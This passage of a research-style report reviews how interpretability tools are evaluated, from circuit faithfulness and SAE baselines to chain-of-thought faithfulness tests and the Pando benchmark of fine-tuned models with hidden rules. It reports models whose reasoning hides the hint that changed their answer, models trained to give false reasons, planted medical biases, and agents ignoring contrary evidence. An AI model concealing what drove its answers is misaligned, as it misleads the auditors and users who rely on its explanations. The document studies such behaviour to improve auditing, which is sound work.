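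The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but small improvements are still hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures clearly separated the variants from noise. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is steady but can be high even when the features are wrong, as the synthetic tests show. The audit could not check description scores or causal editing against known features, because the artificial features have no words attached and don't belong to a language model.

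Another check is whether retraining produces the same features. Chanin cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. That figure also needs a random baseline, since two large random dictionaries will contain some similar directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* provides one and found that, in training runs with limited compute, agreement between seeds could stay within 1.5% of the random level even when reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

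Some defenders argue instead that SAEs are useful, because researchers can steer a language model by adding a feature's direction to its activations. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, SAEs did worse at this than simpler methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. If they are right, engineers have a reason to use SAEs, but adding a direction can change the output even if the network doesn't use that direction on its own.

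A particular feature could still be real. Suppose a chemist believes that one SAE feature in a molecular model represents aromatic rings. The chemist can find the best aromatic-ring feature in a frozen SAE and in an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the model, then score all three features on new molecules. If the original feature scores clearly higher and reappears after retraining, the chemist can remove it from the activations and check whether predictions change for aromatic molecules but stay the same for others. The same controls apply to SAEs trained on cell and protein models.

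### How much of a network's behaviour does a circuit reproduce?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, which here has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this report. They keep the circuit $\mathcal C$ running normally, replace the activations of everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour of the full network $\mathcal N$ survives:

$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

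Here $m$ measures performance on the task, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the network with every component replaced. Often $m$ is the difference between the network's raw scores (logits) for two possible answers.

Suppose the full network gives the right answer a score 4 points higher than the wrong one, so $m(\mathcal N)=4$. With every component replaced by its activation on an input where the other answer is right, the preference reverses, and $m(\varnothing)=-2$. If the circuit alone gives 2.5, its faithfulness is

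$$f=\frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=\frac{4.5}{6}=0.75.$$

Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that reduce the network's performance on the task. Such a circuit might give $m(\mathcal C)=5.2$ and $f=1.2$. It describes the network less accurately because it performs the task better than the network does.

The formula sets zero at the score of an empty circuit, not a random one. If a task is so easy that many random circuits of the same size reach 0.7, a score of 0.75 is unimpressive. A tester should therefore also score random circuits and run the circuit search on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which searches found circuits even in small random networks.

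A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score and still be incomplete. In an example from the same paper, two components each copy a binary input $X$, so that $A=X$ and $B=X$, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Setting just one of them to zero does not change the output, so a circuit that contains only $A$ or only $B$ has a faithfulness of 1. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, because the two circuits are the same size and play identical roles.

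A tester can identify the correct circuit with a different intervention, setting each component to 1 in turn while the input is 0. When $A$ is set to 1, the network outputs 1 but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. The tester knew where to intervene because the example has only two components. In a large network, finding interventions that distinguish between the possible circuits is an unsolved problem.

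### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until recently, researchers tested each new circuit method on tasks and measures of their own choosing. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared set, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with two tracks. In the *circuit localization* track, the goal is to find the components and connections that carry out a task. In the *causal variable localization* track, the goal is to find where a network stores a particular intermediate quantity. Each track has a public leaderboard, where researchers can submit methods to be scored on data the researchers cannot see.

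Both tracks use four tasks:

- choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the task for which GPT-2 small has a well-known circuit
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt states the colour
- answering multiple-choice science questions at school level, from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

The models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million weights, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. Llama answered 93% of the easier ARC questions correctly, while GPT-2 small answered 3%. A circuit would explain nothing about a task the model cannot do, so the benchmark needs models that perform well.

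For the circuit track, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, so that the choice of size does not decide which method wins. They summarise the results in two ways because people use circuits for two purposes. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards methods that find components that help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 penalises circuits that do better than the network as well as those that do worse. Researchers who want to know how a network computes an answer, mistakes included, need this second measure.

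In MIB, attribution methods, which estimate each component's effect, and methods that learn which components to mask did best at finding circuits. On InterpBench's planted circuits, ACDC had clearly beaten edge attribution patching, possibly because the slopes in those networks were unusually small. Attribution's good results on ordinary language models fit that explanation but do not confirm it, because the two benchmarks measure different things. Nobody knows the true circuit for most of MIB's models, so the score measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also included one model with a planted circuit for the name task, on which they could check the connections directly.

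In the other track, SAE features were no better than *neurons*, the individual numbers in a network's activations. This is a harder standard than a random baseline, since neurons come with the network and need no extra training. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns from examples of the variable it should find. An SAE is trained without such examples, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. But a researcher who already knows which variable to look for has little reason to train an SAE.

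ARC, the science task, is a weak test of whether a circuit includes the model's scientific knowledge. Each question is paired with a *counterfactual input*, a changed version of the question, and activations outside the circuit are replaced with the ones from that version. For ARC, the changed version may label the options with different symbols or list them in a different order, which changes the label of the right answer. Suppose a question asks which material conducts electricity, and the changed version only moves "copper" from A to C. A component that represents the fact that copper conducts should have much the same activation in both versions, so replacing its activation makes almost no difference, and a circuit can leave the component out without losing faithfulness.

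Such pairs test whether a method can find how a model turns its choice into a letter. To test whether the method can find the knowledge behind the choice, the second question would have to ask something different, such as which material insulates, and keep the options in the same order. School-level questions also rarely need a multi-step calculation like the one in the potassium chlorate problem.

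### Matching a network to an algorithm

The causal variable track uses *interchange interventions*, which Méloux and colleagues also used on their "exclusive or" network. The researcher runs the proposed algorithm and the network on a base input, replaces one intermediate value in each with its value from a source input, and checks whether the two still give the same answer. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs for which the answers match.

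The test needs to know where the variable is, and a network may spread one variable over many neurons. Suppose a network that detects two fragments stores $u$ (1 if an ether is present, otherwise 0) and $v$ (the same for an amine) in two neurons as

$$h_1=u+v,\qquad h_2=u-v.$$

The base molecule has only an ether, so its neurons $(h_1,h_2)$ are $(1,1)$. The source has only an amine, so its neurons are $(1,-1)$. To change only the ether variable, the tester needs the state for a molecule with neither fragment, $(0,0)$. Copying $h_1$ from the source changes nothing, and copying $h_2$ gives $(1,-1)$, which removes the ether but also adds an amine. The tester can instead work with the combinations $u=(h_1+h_2)/2$ and $v=(h_1-h_2)/2$. Replacing the base's $u$ with the source's value of 0 and converting back to neurons gives $(0,0)$.

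*Distributed alignment search* finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the space of activations, treats a few of the new axes as the variable, and exchanges only the values along those axes between runs. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answers after the exchange match the algorithm's as often as possible.

The rotation is an *alignment map*, a translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) objects that if the map can take any form, it can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. The network that computes "exclusive or" shows how this can happen. Suppose that at one layer the four possible inputs produce four arbitrary activations, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$. The proposed algorithm first works out "A or B" and "A and B", then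 answers 1 if only the first is true.

| Input (A, B) | Activation | Network's answer | "A or B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $p$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | $q$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | $r$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | $s$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the base is $(0,1)$ and we copy the value of "A and B" from the source $(1,1)$, both variables are 1, so the algorithm outputs 0. An unrestricted map can translate this pair into $s$, for which the network also outputs 0. If the base is $(0,0)$ instead, "A or B" is 0 and "A and B" is 1 after the same copy. No input produces that combination, but the algorithm still outputs 0, and the map can translate it into any unused activation for which the network outputs 0.

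Every intervention succeeds, wherever the four activations lie. A different map would work equally well for the algorithm that computes "A without B" and "B without A". Accuracy is high because the map looks up the right activation for each case, so it isn't evidence of which algorithm the network follows. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues show that such methods can find explanations even for random networks.

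The usual reply is to limit the map's form in advance. A rotation, for example, cannot assign each activation separately, so it fits only if a few directions in the activations already carry the variable. That is a claim about the network, and it could be false. The paper on dead salmons accepts such limits if researchers report them as assumptions, not findings. But more than one explanation can still fit, and a network could store a variable in a curved pattern that no rotation can isolate. A poor score therefore means that the network does not use the algorithm or that the assumption about how it stores variables is wrong.

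Even a rotation is flexible enough to fit many accidental patterns. A full rotation of 2,304 activations, the number in Gemma-2-2B, has about 2.7 million adjustable values. Aleksandar Makelov and others also warned in a 2023 study that exchanging activations along a learned direction can switch on a pathway that the network does not normally use. A researcher should therefore fix the form of the map and the number of axes before training, measure accuracy on inputs the map has not seen, and repeat the whole search on randomised copies of the network. If a more flexible map seems necessary, the searches on those copies must use it too.

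## Does looking inside a language model reveal more than asking it?

The easiest way to find out why a language model chose an answer is to read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. If that reasoning is reliable, there is little point in training a probe or a sparse autoencoder to learn the same thing. A fair test of internal methods therefore starts by checking how reliable the written reasoning is.

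### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers a chemistry question with B. A tester asks again, adding a hint that a professor believes the answer is D, which is wrong. If the model switches to D, the hint presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The tester counts how often the reasoning mentions the hint, using only the questions where the model switched to the hinted answer. Because the tester added the cause of the switch, this test doesn't require knowing how the model solves chemistry problems.

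Yanda Chen and others ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%.

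Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 300 MMLU questions and 198 from GPQA. Five of the hints were sentences or labels that pointed to a wrong answer, and they switched the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. The reasoning did so in 70% of cases overall, from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation.

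| Hint | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 36% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 54% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 70% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 78% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this test and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria. The choice of judge can make a large difference. Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three language models where the search found nothing. This raised the rate for the professor's opinion from 54% to 97%. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then claims to solve the problem independently passes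 a keyword search, but a stricter judge may reject it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one scoring method and seventh under the other.

Some of the switches may also have been accidents. Any change to a prompt can change the answer of a model that is unsure, and Young ran each question only once without a hint. His sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, led to a switch in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If the text hints caused accidental switches at roughly the same rate, these would make up about 9% of all the cases, but nearly 30% of those with the "earlier conversation" hint. In those accidental cases there was no influence for the reasoning to acknowledge, so the true rate of acknowledgment for that hint could be well above 36%.

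Which text the tester reads also matters. Many models write a long draft before a short final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the drafts and 29% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the draft anyway. Under either explanation, a doctor who sees only the final answer can miss the hint.

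A model could get a perfect score on the hint test by always claiming that a hint influenced it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, close this loophole by also counting false claims. Another language model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would have answered without the hint. Their score is

$$\sqrt{\text{share of real influences detected}\times\text{share of non-influences recognised}}.$$

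A model whose reasoning always attributes its answer to the hint scores $\sqrt{1\times0}=0$. A model whose reasoning reveals 60% of the real influences and falsely reports an influence in 10% of the other cases scores $\sqrt{0.6\times0.9}\approx0.73$.

Hase and Potts also trained models to write reasoning that makes such predictions easier. This raised the score on hints by 35 points. But accuracy rose by only 2 points for predictions about related questions, such as the same question about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. A model can therefore learn to report planted hints without its reasoning becoming much more useful for predicting how it would answer a related chemistry question.

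### Left out or untrue?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can fail the hint test by being incomplete rather than unfaithful. A few paragraphs of reasoning have to leave out most of the operations a network performs. Reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other steps that led to the answer.

They tested this on three sets of questions, two of them on school science, with models of 3 to 8 billion weights. At least 80% of the reasoning failed the hint test. They then replaced the reasoning that failed with three dots. In many of the settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60%, so the text had mattered in those cases.

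A more detailed experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the original question and $c$ the reasoning written for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning written for that. If $p(x,c)$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c),$$

averaged over many questions. For example, suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.1. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Removing the hint but inserting the reasoning written under its influence raises it to 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.4. With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though they used only reasoning that did not mention the hint.

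This shows that the text is not always an afterthought, but it does not make the text a faithful account. Suppose the hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for D, and the model then follows its own argument. The argument helped cause the answer, but a reader would wrongly expect the model to choose D even without the professor's hint. Leaving out the hint is a serious omission for an auditor who wants to know what the answer depends on.

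Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled 128 pieces of reasoning per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ samples with a switched answer mention it, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint reached almost 0.9 under the professor's hint, but it barely rose with more samples for hints in the metadata. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete, not unfaithful. But this chance rises with more samples even if the model mentions the hint at random. A model that does so in 13% of samples also reaches about 0.9 after 16, while one that almost never mentions it stays near zero. Their automatic judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real according to the team's own annotations,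 and the chance of at least one false alarm grows over 16 samples. A scientist also usually reads only one sample of the reasoning, which may not mention the hint.

### Taking the evidence away

A scientist may worry, more specifically, about whether a model's conclusion came from the data or from memory. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves that a record of one run cannot settle this. Two AI agents could write the same analysis of a dataset and give the same answer, even though only one of them would change its answer if the data pointed the other way. Nobody who sees only their records could tell which one that is.

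Their remedy is to change the data. For each question, they made one version with the evidence intact but the rows and labels shuffled, one with the evidence removed, and one with it reversed. They had chosen in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support, such as the type of cell in which a gene is most active, and they recomputed it on each version. In one run, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The team had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and its answer received full marks on the benchmark.

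Zhang and Li count a correct answer as *evidence-grounded* only if the agent also changes its answer or says the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. They used 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and ran each question three times.

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without any data | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded |
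|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Accidental switches do not explain these results, because shuffling the data changed answers no more often than a second run on the same data. The agents' prior knowledge probably explains them. On ten of the questions, the team replaced gene names with meaningless codes. This reduced accuracy without the data from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but hardly changed accuracy with the data. It also made the agents follow reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could analyse the data, but often didn't rely on their analysis when they recognised the gene.

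The last column of the table is a harsh measure because an agent that keeps its answer after the right gene disappears may have used the remaining data to rule out the other options, which is legitimate when it has to choose one. About a fifth of the correct runs fit that pattern. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict a well-known fact. However, in most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed biologically ordinary reversals only slightly more often.

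When language models grading the agents' work knew the original answer key, they nearly always scored a run that followed the reversed data lower than one that ignored the data. Telling the models to grade the use of evidence helped with reversed data but only partly with missing data.

The proof applies to anyone who sees only the record, the answer and the answer key. Two agents that would respond differently to new data must differ inside, so a method that looks inside them could in principle tell them apart without a new experiment. Whether existing methods can do something like this is an empirical question.

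### The elicitation confounder

When an interpretability tool helps an auditor find out how a model makes decisions, it may have revealed something hidden, or only something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. In the second case, the tool's help is not evidence that looking inside the model reveals more than asking it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *elicitation confounder* and presents a benchmark built to control for it.

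They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each question describes a car to buy, a film to watch or a request that may violate a policy, using ten fields such as price or colour. Every rule is a randomly chosen decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. For example, under a two-field rule, the answer might be yes for new cars under \$60,000 and used cars over \$20,000. They kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of test inputs.

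One third of the models learned to give the true reason for their decision after each answer, one third to answer without a reason, and one third to give a false reason from a different tree that uses none of the same fields as the true one. The tester therefore knows in advance whether asking a model should help.

An auditor, the language model GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers, and may also get one tool's output on the same inputs. It writes a rule, which another language model, GPT-4.1, applies to 90 new inputs. Accuracy is the share of these predictions that match the fine-tuned model's answers. To test asking the model directly, the team starts the fine-tuned model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", then gives the auditor the next ten tokens. Ten tokens can barely hold two conditions, so this baseline may be too weak for rules with three or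 four fields.

A formula limits how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0\le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^\star(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input.

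In the proof, $\eta$ is the probability that the answer is yes. The best predictor picks the likelier answer and is right with probability $\tfrac12+|\eta-\tfrac12|$, so the gain in accuracy from $W$ cannot exceed the average amount by which $W$ changes $\eta$. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that average is at most the square root of half the information gained.

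If the tool adds no information, the gain is zero. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) of information per answer, which is very little, so the formula is most useful for explaining why a tool cannot improve on a complete and honest explanation. The formula applies only to perfect predictors. GPT-5.1 isn't one, so it might benefit from a tool that only draws attention to something already visible in the ten examples, or it might fail to use information that the tool provides.

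### What the auditor gained

The table shows the results for the main tools. The *logit lens* converts activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. *Circuit tracing* estimates which features influence one another on the way to the answer. *RelP*, or relevance patching, refines the gradient by changing the rules for passing signals back through the network. The *field score* combines the share of the rule's fields that the auditor names with the share of named fields that are correct. An auditor who names two of the rule's three fields and one wrong field scores 67%.

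| Given to the auditor besides ten examples | Accuracy, no explanation (%) | Accuracy, true explanation (%) | Accuracy, false explanation (%) | Field score, no explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
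| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked best. When they gave false reasons or none, the two gradient methods, the plain gradient and RelP, improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, while the other tools did about as well as no tool. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points on either side, so the plain gradient's advantage is less certain than RelP's. All tools were tested on the same models and examples, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest.

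Zhong and colleagues also tested a stronger black-box baseline than the auditor with no tool. Their program assumes the rule is a decision tree, generates many trees that fit the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. It reached 77.1% accuracy when the models gave no explanations and 78.5% when they gave false ones, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for RelP. GPT-5.1 was not told that the rule was a tree. Knowing the right type of rule improved accuracy almost as much as using the best internal method. RelP was still clearly better at naming the fields, with 78% compared with the program's 68%.

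The field scores also show that the gradient methods found more than their accuracy suggests. For rules with four fields, RelP raised the field score from 34% to 57% but accuracy only from 57% to 61%. A tree with four fields has 16 end points, each with its own answer, and ten examples cover at most ten of them. Even someone who knew every field and threshold but had to learn the answers from the ten examples would be right only about 74% of the time. The gradient scores in Pando give the size of each field's influence, not its direction or threshold, so they could help with only part of the task.

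### Why gradients helped and the other tools did not

For each tool, Zhong and colleagues computed one importance score per field in 80 of the car models, then examined what explained the differences between scores. The score for "brand" might be high whatever rule the model uses, or it might depend on whether the brand is Toyota or BMW. It might also be high only in models whose rule uses the brand, in which case an auditor could use it to find out whether a model's rule does so.

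| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0% | 2% |
| SAE features, ranked by rarity | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The logit lens produced much the same output for a field whether or not the rule used it. Like a probe, it can pick up information that the network does not use. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the difference between the raw scores for "yes" and "no" is to each word, so a field that does not affect the answer tends to get a low score.

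This explanation fits the logit lens but not the SAE features in the last row, whose scores hardly depended on anything the team measured. The SAEs came from a public collection trained on ordinary Gemma, while the models learned the rules later, through fine-tuning, so the SAEs may have had no feature for the decision. The team also matched features to fields by their written descriptions, which would have missed a useful feature if its description was vague. The result is evidence against using ready-made SAEs and their labels in this way, but an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model might do better.

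The team looked for something better than RelP by having an AI coding agent try to improve the auditor for about 25 hours, at a cost of roughly \$600. The agent tried 78 variants and gained 1 to 2 points of accuracy, mostly within the margin of error.

### From cars to compounds

None of these tasks is scientific, but the same design can be used for scientific ones. A tester could replace the car's ten fields with ten properties of a compound, plant a rule about nitro groups and molecular weight, and again vary whether the model explains itself truthfully. Each internal method would then have to reveal more than the tester could learn from the same examples and a few direct questions.

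The advantage of gradients is less certain to carry over. In Pando, every relevant fact has its own words in the input, so adding up the scores for "price" is easy. A medical question may give a creatinine level, an age and a weight, and leave the model to infer that the kidneys are failing. High scores for those three numbers would not show that the model had made that inference. Gradients can also miss an input when an output has levelled off, as they did in the hand-built chemistry networks.

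A scientific version of this test would also have to account for what the auditor already knows. Nobody can guess a random rule about cars, but an auditor that knows chemistry might guess a sensible rule for toxicity without looking at the model. Planting some rules that contradict established chemistry would show whether the auditor's answers come from the model or from its prior knowledge.

### When training damages the test model

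The test models could also be partly responsible for the negative results. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a test model should follow its planted rule, keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and produce text and activations that look normal. Otherwise, a tool might fail on the test model but work on a normal one, or succeed only by detecting traces of the training that planted the rule.

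They measured general knowledge with the MMLU benchmark and conversation with MT-Bench. To check whether the reasoning still looked natural, they had a language model guess whether solutions to school maths problems came from the test model or the original. An accuracy of 50% means that it could not tell. They also took the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text, translated it into words and counted how many of the words were related to the planted behaviour.

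On these checks, 80 of Pando's car models that had learned to answer without giving a reason scored 86% for conversation but only 47% for natural reasoning, on a scale where the original Gemma scores 100%. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no explanation. Training on bare yes-or-no answers had damaged the models' ability to explain their decisions, which the "just ask" baseline depends on.

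The team retrained the 80 models on the same rules, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) instead of Pando's *supervised fine-tuning*. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the right answer, while DPO trains it to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The retrained models were much closer to the original. The logit lens also tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most knowledge and conversational ability. Changes in the checks accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its accuracy change.

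Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. The better a model did on MMLU, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its quirk, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This suggests that Pando may underestimate the logit lens. We can't infer from this whether the lens would beat an auditor who questions an undamaged model, because the model's own explanations may also improve.

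Another remedy is to move a fine-tuned model part of the way back to the original. If $W_0$ are the original weights and $W_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the merged model has weights

$$(1-q)\,W_0+q\,W_1.$$

In one medical model, the planted behaviour was as strong at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$, but too weak at $q=0.6$. Knowledge and natural reasoning recovered as $q$ fell. A tester can therefore lower $q$ to undo some of the damage without losing the planted rule, but has to check how far $q$ can fall.

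### Three planted biases in medical answers

Wang and colleagues then planted biases in Llama-3.1-8B. One set of models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. Another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. The questions came from four medical exam collections, with artificial ones added for training. For each bias, the team also used matching questions without the relevant patient detail to check that the model did not give the biased answer every time.

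The team trained the models on only the biased answers, with no reasoning attached, so any reasoning the models wrote in the test was left over from the original model rather than taught. This setup resembles a real medical model that has absorbed a bias from its data more closely than Pando's scripted explanations do.

The team audited 163 models whose bias was strong enough. The auditor, a language model with 31 billion weights, started with ten examples of biased answers. It then had 15 turns to question the model and request a tool's output. One tool pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, a second was the *Jacobian lens*, a variant of the logit lens, and a third listed the most active SAE features. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

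Auditors found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three tools helped with the racial bias, but the honesty tool made the result for the age bias worse by 0.21 points. Questioning alone worked better when the model's reasoning openly used the bias (a strong rank correlation of 0.79), and whether it did so varied from one bias to another.

The realism checks were not consistently related to how visible a bias was. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens produced more bias-related words for those with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it produced fewer for those with better conversational ability (correlation −0.40). The paper concludes that the checks predict how visible a bias will be. They are related to visibility in these models, but someone studying a new bias could not tell in advance whether better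 scores would make it more or less visible.

These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that realism itself made the tools work better. Many of the 163 models are also variants of one another, trained for the same bias with slightly different settings, so they provide less evidence than 163 independent models would. The checks are only proxies for realism, and Wang and colleagues warn that people could train models to score well on them without making the models more realistic.

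### Stronger models

The experiments with planted rules and biases all used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the strongest current systems. Models this small write less informative reasoning, which could make internal methods look more useful than they would be on a better model. But a stronger model might write convincing reasoning for a decision it made on other grounds, which would make asking it less reliable. Zhang and Li's tests include current models but cover only their behaviour.

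*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to test methods that look inside a model, using some of the strongest open models in mathematics. Participants get an olympiad problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. They must predict from the model's internals whether it will still answer correctly after the change. The organisers plan to use at least eight models and 180 problems, half of them never published.

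The first results come from a model with 8 billion weights. A probe on its activations predicted correctly in 58% of cases, and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning did so in 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The reported margins are 7.5 points for the probe and 10 for the other method, so the probe may have done no better than guessing.

The competition has no planted rule, and the answer key comes from running each model on many altered problems. It can therefore show whether a method predicts failures, but not whether the method's account of the computation is right. The organisers acknowledge that they are assuming a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not reveal whether its solution is robust. An auditor with a real model could also alter the problem a few times and check the answers, so to be worth using, an internal method would have to predict failures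 more accurately or with less work than that.

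## What can serve as the answer key when nobody planted a rule?

Like the AIMO organisers, researchers can score an explanation by altering the input and running the model again. They delete the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Biologists can also compare an explanation with laboratory results, and people who study circuits can compare it with a published analysis. A low score on any of these may mean that the method misreports the model or that the model never learned the biology, and a further test is needed to tell which.

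### Deleting what the method highlights

Suppose an input $x$ has $n$ positions, and let $x^{(k)}$ be the same input after the tester masks the $k$ positions that a method ranks highest. If $p$ is the model's predicted probability, the deletion score is the average

$$A_{\text{del}}=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}p\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

A low score is good because it means the prediction collapsed early. The insertion score is the same average, but the tester starts from a fully masked input and restores the highest-ranked positions first, and a high score is good.

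A small example shows why testers use both deletion and insertion scores. A network takes four DNA bases and outputs 0.9 if the middle two are intact and 0.1 otherwise. A method that ranks the middle two first gets a deletion score of $(0.9+4\times0.1)/5=0.26$, and one that ranks them last gets 0.58. But a method that ranks one middle base first and the other last also gets 0.26, because losing either base breaks the pattern. The insertion score differs between the correct ranking and the one that splits the pair, at 0.58 and 0.26 respectively.

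The weakness of both scores is that the masked input is unlike the training data. For DNA, testers often mask bases with the letter N, which stands for an unknown base. Ordinary training sequences contain few Ns, so the network's output may fall because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of whether the masked bases mattered. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) warn that such tests depend on the model behaving reliably on unfamiliar inputs, which nobody can guarantee.

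A tester can reduce the problem by replacing bases with other bases, and by comparing the drop with the drop after masking other positions. Those positions should form a similar pattern, because ten scattered Ns damage the sequence in ten places, while ten Ns in a row damage it in only one.

### Retraining after deletion

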